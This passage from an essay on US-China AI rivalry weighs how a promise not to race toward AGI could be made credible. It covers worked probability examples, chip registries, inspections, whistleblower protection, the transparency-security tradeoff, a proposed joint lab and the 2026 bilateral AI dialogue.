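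Other American readers were divided. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took the companies at their word and presented their appeals as an admission that they do not trust themselves to control what they are building. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that column but suggested that the companies might just want rules that keep out new competitors. Terry (2026), in the conservative National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

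*Global Times* and Trump adviser Sacks gave much the same explanation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) blamed Anthropic's business interests, and Sacks blamed the companies' wish to control their regulators. Their agreement does not make the explanation correct. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared its competitors would also ask for rules that bind everyone, because a trust dilemma works the same way among companies as among states. A request for such rules therefore cannot show whether the company is sincere. The commercial motive is real in either case, since Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals and perhaps from rules that smaller American competitors find expensive.

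If a president renounced a crash program while advisers like Sacks were publicly calling the fear of AI a panic, Chinese analysts would have good reason to doubt that the promise would outlast the next change of mood in Washington. From abroad, a sincere but divided government can look much like one that intends to cheat, and a rival that has to plan years ahead may treat the two the same way.

### How Washington reads Chinese restraint

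There is much less evidence about American reactions to Chinese promises, mainly because Beijing has not promised to stay out of a race to AGI. Xi has proposed a global framework for AI governance, and the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, as Castillo and Chan note. An American who shares Remler's view that Beijing's talk of safety masks political control would find the second statement especially easy to dismiss, since the speaker runs an agency that polices dissent. But neither statement included an offer to limit China's own progress, so doubting them is different from rejecting a promise not to race.

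Americans can also have doubts before China says anything. According to The Straits Times, Amodei told CBS News on September 13 that the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal to slow down was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Guo's reply the next day did not resolve that dilemma. An American hawk could quote the reply as a refusal, while a dove could answer that the US government had not offered China anything to refuse.

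## What would make a renunciation harder to dismiss?

A renunciation is harder to dismiss if it comes with an offer that a state with a hidden program would hesitate to make. Suppose the United States promised not to run a crash program and also offered to let Chinese inspectors into its largest data centers. Suppose too that a government that meant to hold back would make this offer with probability 0.9, and one that meant to cheat would make it with probability 0.2, since inspectors might find its program. Chinese planners start, as before, with 0.375 confidence in American restraint. Out of 1,000 cases, the United States holds back in 375 and makes the offer in about 338 of those, and it races in the other 625 and makes the offer in 125 of those. The offer should raise the planners' confidence to 338/463, or about 0.73, whereas a bare promise raised it only to 0.40. At 0.73 they would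 hold back in every earlier example except the prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of confidence is enough.

The 0.9 chance that an honest government would make the offer is optimistic, because honest governments also dislike foreign inspectors. If an honest United States would make the offer only three times in ten, Chinese confidence would rise to just 0.47, and planners who need 1/2 would still race. How much the offer raises confidence depends on how many times likelier an honest state is than a cheat to make it. Starting from 0.375, that ratio has to exceed 5/3 for confidence to pass 1/2, and about 2.3 for it to pass 11/19. Making inspections easier for an honest state to accept therefore helps as much as making them harder for a cheat to pass.

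If inspectors would find a hidden program half the time and they find nothing, confidence in the renunciation rises again, from 0.73 to about 0.84. The second figure is a little too high, because a state that cheats but still admits inspectors has probably hidden its program well. The Soviet officers who toured American laboratories in 1991 went further and assumed that their hosts had prepared everything, so a clean inspection taught them nothing.

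### What each added cost would prove

| Added to the promise | What it would show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A law against funding a program | The legislature agrees, and open budgets are closed to it | Secret budgets, private money, repeal |
| A list of declared facilities | Where the state says its large computers are | Computers missing from the list |
| Outside inspectors | What the declared computers are doing | Everything at other sites |
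| Protection for whistleblowers | The state will risk exposure by its own staff | Whether staff would dare to speak |
| A reciprocity clause | Very little | What happens after a false alarm |
| Coverage of companies working for the state | Contractors are not a loophole | Companies working for themselves |

An American president could fairly easily offer a legal ban on spending for a crash program. Foreign analysts could read it, officials who spent the money anyway would be breaking the law, and an honest government would give up nothing it had planned to do. Congress restricted anti-satellite tests by law in 1985. A later Congress could repeal the spending ban, but only in public, so rivals would get a warning that they would not get from a quiet change of mind in the White House. A similar Chinese law would prove less, because China's courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party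 and could not make its leaders obey the law.

Declared facilities and inspectors work best together. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a post by Nick Marsh for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes two suspicions that could break an agreement between the United States and China. Each side might suspect the other of hiding chips, or of using disclosed chips to train models beyond the agreed terms. Inspectors at declared sites could address the second suspicion. For the first, Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research center Constellation, proposes a registry of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain power. American intelligence agencies could start one without China's help, since data centers are large and run hot, and the two countries could compare registries later.

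Outsiders can rarely tell what a data center is for, but with a registry they could check whether it was listed, and an unlisted one would be a breach whatever it was running. Small omissions would still matter. If the United States had 14.3 million AI chips, as the think tank CSIS estimated for the end of 2025, a registry that missed 1 percent would leave 143,000 unaccounted for, more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei has at its whole Horinger campus.

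Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites and inspectors would miss. Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowers, third-party auditors and controls built into chips as extra layers of checking. Suppose a secret program employs 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 63 percent a year. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance would raise this to about 86 percent. Where the state punishes leaks harshly, each person's chance could plausibly be a tenth of the original, and the yearly chance of exposure would be less than 10 percent. So a Chinese promise to protect whistleblowers would need much more than a statute behind it. The Soviet Union began an enlarged biological weapons program around 1970 and ran it for about two decades, and outsiders learned of it mainly from defectors.

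A reciprocity clause, which releases each state from its promise if the other breaks it, is weak evidence of honesty, because a state that plans to cheat can accept one as easily as an honest state can. It does make an honest state more willing to accept inspections, since its rival has to accept them too. But it also lets a false alarm end the deal. Suppose each side's analysts raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years, as in the earlier example of poor intelligence. Two honest states would then have an 81 percent chance of getting through one year without an alarm, and only about a 35 percent chance of getting through five. If the false alarm rate were 1 percent, their five-year chance would be about 90 percent. When intelligence is poor, negotiators should therefore require a state to ask questions and inspect before it can leave.

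A promise that covers only governments leaves out most AGI development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 discussion at the US Capitol among about 80 people from government, research and industry. Several speakers argued that rivalry among companies, rather than any state plan, drives the race toward AGI, and that governments mostly respond to it. They also doubted that a centralized "Manhattan Project for AI" was feasible in an industry so open, global and private.

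A state could extend its promise to laboratories that work for it under contract, sell it shares or use its computers. Foreign analysts could check some of this in public contract records. But a broad definition of these laboratories would cover nearly every leading American one, and an honest government might refuse it, while a narrow definition would let the government move the work to a company the promise didn't cover. Participants at the Capitol wanted officials to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, instead of arguing about AGI. Following that advice, a state could promise not to fund or supply computers for AI research that runs with little human supervision. This would be narrower than a renunciation of AGI, but a rival would know better what counted as breaking it.

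### When proof exposes too much

Monitoring that proves a state is honest may also show its rival which weapons the state does have and how to defeat them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the *transparency-security tradeoff*. It is why states rarely agree to limit arms, despite the money they would save. Where no level of monitoring is both informative and safe enough, the two states keep racing, although both would rather stop.

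An example with invented numbers shows where an agreement becomes possible. Security costs are measured in the same points as the earlier payoffs, and the rival wants at least an 80 percent chance of catching a hidden program.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a hidden program | Security cost to an honest state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Inspectors at declared sites | 0.6 | 1 |
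| Inspectors anywhere, with access to code and records | 0.9 | 4 |

Only the strictest monitoring satisfies the rival, and it lowers an honest state's payoff by 4 points. On the corrected payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, mutual restraint is worth 10 points and a mutual race 1, so the state gains 9 points by avoiding the race and should accept the monitoring. If its leaders value mutual restraint at only 3 points, avoiding the race gains them only 2 and they should refuse. Katzke and Futerman expect states to tolerate a good deal of exposure because a race to superintelligence would be very dangerous, but that holds only for leaders who share their view of the danger.

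Even talks can reveal too much. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that before the two governments resumed their AI talks, former American officials recommended them partly for what Washington might learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Talks can serve this purpose and others, but a Chinese official who read the article would have a reason to send delegates who say little.

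### Would a superintelligence project stand apart?

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later argued that two properties of a technology make the tradeoff worse. If outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to see more. If it is deeply integrated into a country's armed forces and economy, inspectors come across more secrets. Long-range missiles are fairly easy to handle on both counts because civilians rarely own them, while laboratories that study dangerous germs are hard on both.

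Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general is one of the hard cases, and that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They claim that a superintelligence project is different, because it would need the very largest data centers and no economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet.

Their argument fits a project with its own sites and staff, like the original Manhattan Project, but not one that a government runs through its leading companies, as the USCC proposed. Those companies already own the largest data centers. Katzke and Futerman add in a footnote that their claim would weaken if algorithms came to need much less computing, and Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that this shift is well under way.

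The claim about integration has a similar weakness. Superintelligence may not be part of the economy, but companies earn their revenue from the chips, researchers, code and earlier models that would go into building it. Inspection is also riskier here than it is for missiles, because an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code might learn how to build a better model, whereas counting silos does not teach anyone to build a better missile. Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites alone could do much of the checking and would show rivals nothing they cannot already see. But satellites show how big a site is, not what it is for, so the least revealing form of monitoring also provides the weakest evidence that a state has kept its word.

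States might be able to create the distinction that the technology lacks. Marsh wants the US government to develop equipment that would limit a data center to *inference* (running a finished model), and only with models from an approved list. Companies could keep selling their services, so they would resist this less than having their chips unplugged. Inspectors could check that the equipment was in place without reading anyone's code, which would ease the tradeoff. Marsh estimates that the work would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, after research and trials on small data centers.

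Restricting data centers to inference would not close off every route to superintelligence. Automated AI researchers run on inference, so a restricted data center could still run thousands of them to develop better algorithms. Somebody would need to train the resulting model elsewhere, but might need only a modest number of hidden chips. A list of permitted models that excluded every model capable of AI research would prevent this, but it would also exclude many of the models that companies most want to sell.

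Marsh suggests a first step smaller than a renunciation, in which the two countries would share information about their AI progress and check each other's large data centers without promising to limit anything. This would let inspectors learn their job before anyone relied on them, though it would not show that either country meant to hold back. Marsh argues that waiting makes the job harder, because the world keeps adding chips and China is building its own supply chain.

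### Promising not to attack

A state that published a list of its data centers would also give its rivals a list of targets. After the September 2026 debate about bombing Chinese data centers, officials in Beijing would almost certainly notice this. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which would address that fear directly. The proposal also calls for openness about American intentions and joint work on dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

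India and Pakistan set a precedent for combining such a promise with declared sites. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither country inspects the other's sites, so the exchange does not show that either list is complete. Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, which would make a complete list impossible.

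A promise not to bomb a rival's program is easier to check than a promise not to build one, because an air strike would be obvious. Covert sabotage is harder to detect, since engineers may mistake it for a fault in their own systems. Promising not to attack could also remove a reason for restraint. In the earlier example, an announced program was worth −22 points to the state running it because of the threat of sabotage. If the rival had sincerely given up sabotage, the same program would be worth the full 100. If superintelligence would be such a prize, a promise not to attack makes sense only in exchange for limits on the program. Mazarr expects gains to come gradually, with no single prize worth a war, so he can propose the promise without asking for limits in return.

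### Building it together

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib reject renunciation and propose sharing the results of AI development instead. They argue that disarmament worked for nuclear weapons partly because a state that builds fewer can spend the money on something better. A state that gives up advanced AI also gives up cures, inventions and wealth, so they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". That objection is strong against a ban on advanced models but weaker against a promise not to run a crash program, since a state could keep that promise and still develop medical AI at an ordinary pace.

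Their alternative depends on models being almost free to copy. If each country gave the other its best model, neither could get far ahead. But either could build a better one in secret and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investments into the joint laboratory. It would hire the best researchers, produce one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would split the computing power for running the model roughly equally.

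A joint laboratory would keep both countries safe only while it was the best in the world, and neither government could be sure of that without knowing that the other had no secret laboratory. A cheat would have an especially good reason to join, since it could combine the joint laboratory's discoveries with its own hidden work. If cheats and honest states were equally likely to join, joining would leave the other side's confidence at 0.375. The plan would still make cheating harder, because a state that sent its best researchers and most of its chips to the joint laboratory would have fewer for a secret one, and its partners would notice if famous scientists stayed home.

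Dividing the computing power would be a large concession by the United States. By CSIS's figures, it had about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025. If the two countries used all of them to run models and split them evenly, the United States would have to give China the use of nearly five million. American policy in 2026 was to keep advanced chips away from China. Other countries might also see the project as a joint crash program, since it would give two powers the world's most capable AI and the largest stock of computing power.

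### What the two governments have agreed

Beijing and Washington are talking about AI again, but not about renouncing anything. Their previous official dialogue took place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In early September, Reuters reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). The two delegations discussed AI alongside trade later that month (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

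The two governments' written accounts of Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, give different names to the resulting dialogue and incident channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and wrote that both sides had agreed to use that term (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese list of results has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a plan to hold meetings, but it would matter a great deal in a renunciation. Federal agencies use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a U.S. promise not to race to it would officially cover far more than anyone intended.

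Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November Bessent had said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set a further limit in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Inspections of American data centers under an international agreement would probably exceed that limit.

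Most outside proposals would keep the channel modest. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises exchanging technical information first and discussing red lines only after trust has grown.

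A channel built this way could not make a renunciation credible on its own, but it could help one last. Under a reciprocity clause, a state that saw something suspicious could ask about it before withdrawing. However, a government can close such a channel in the kind of crisis that makes it most useful. Beijing cancelled the maritime agreement's meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024.

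Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

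Without a text, nobody can say what the two leaders agreed to. Keeping a human involved in the decision could mean having someone check each target or approve a machine's list of a thousand. Press accounts soon differed about the scope. Bessent described an agreement covering military decisions in general, but the introduction to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) limits it to major ones. Neither government has explained how it would work. In November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. Those accounts provided no way to check compliance, but they specified which decision the agreement covered.
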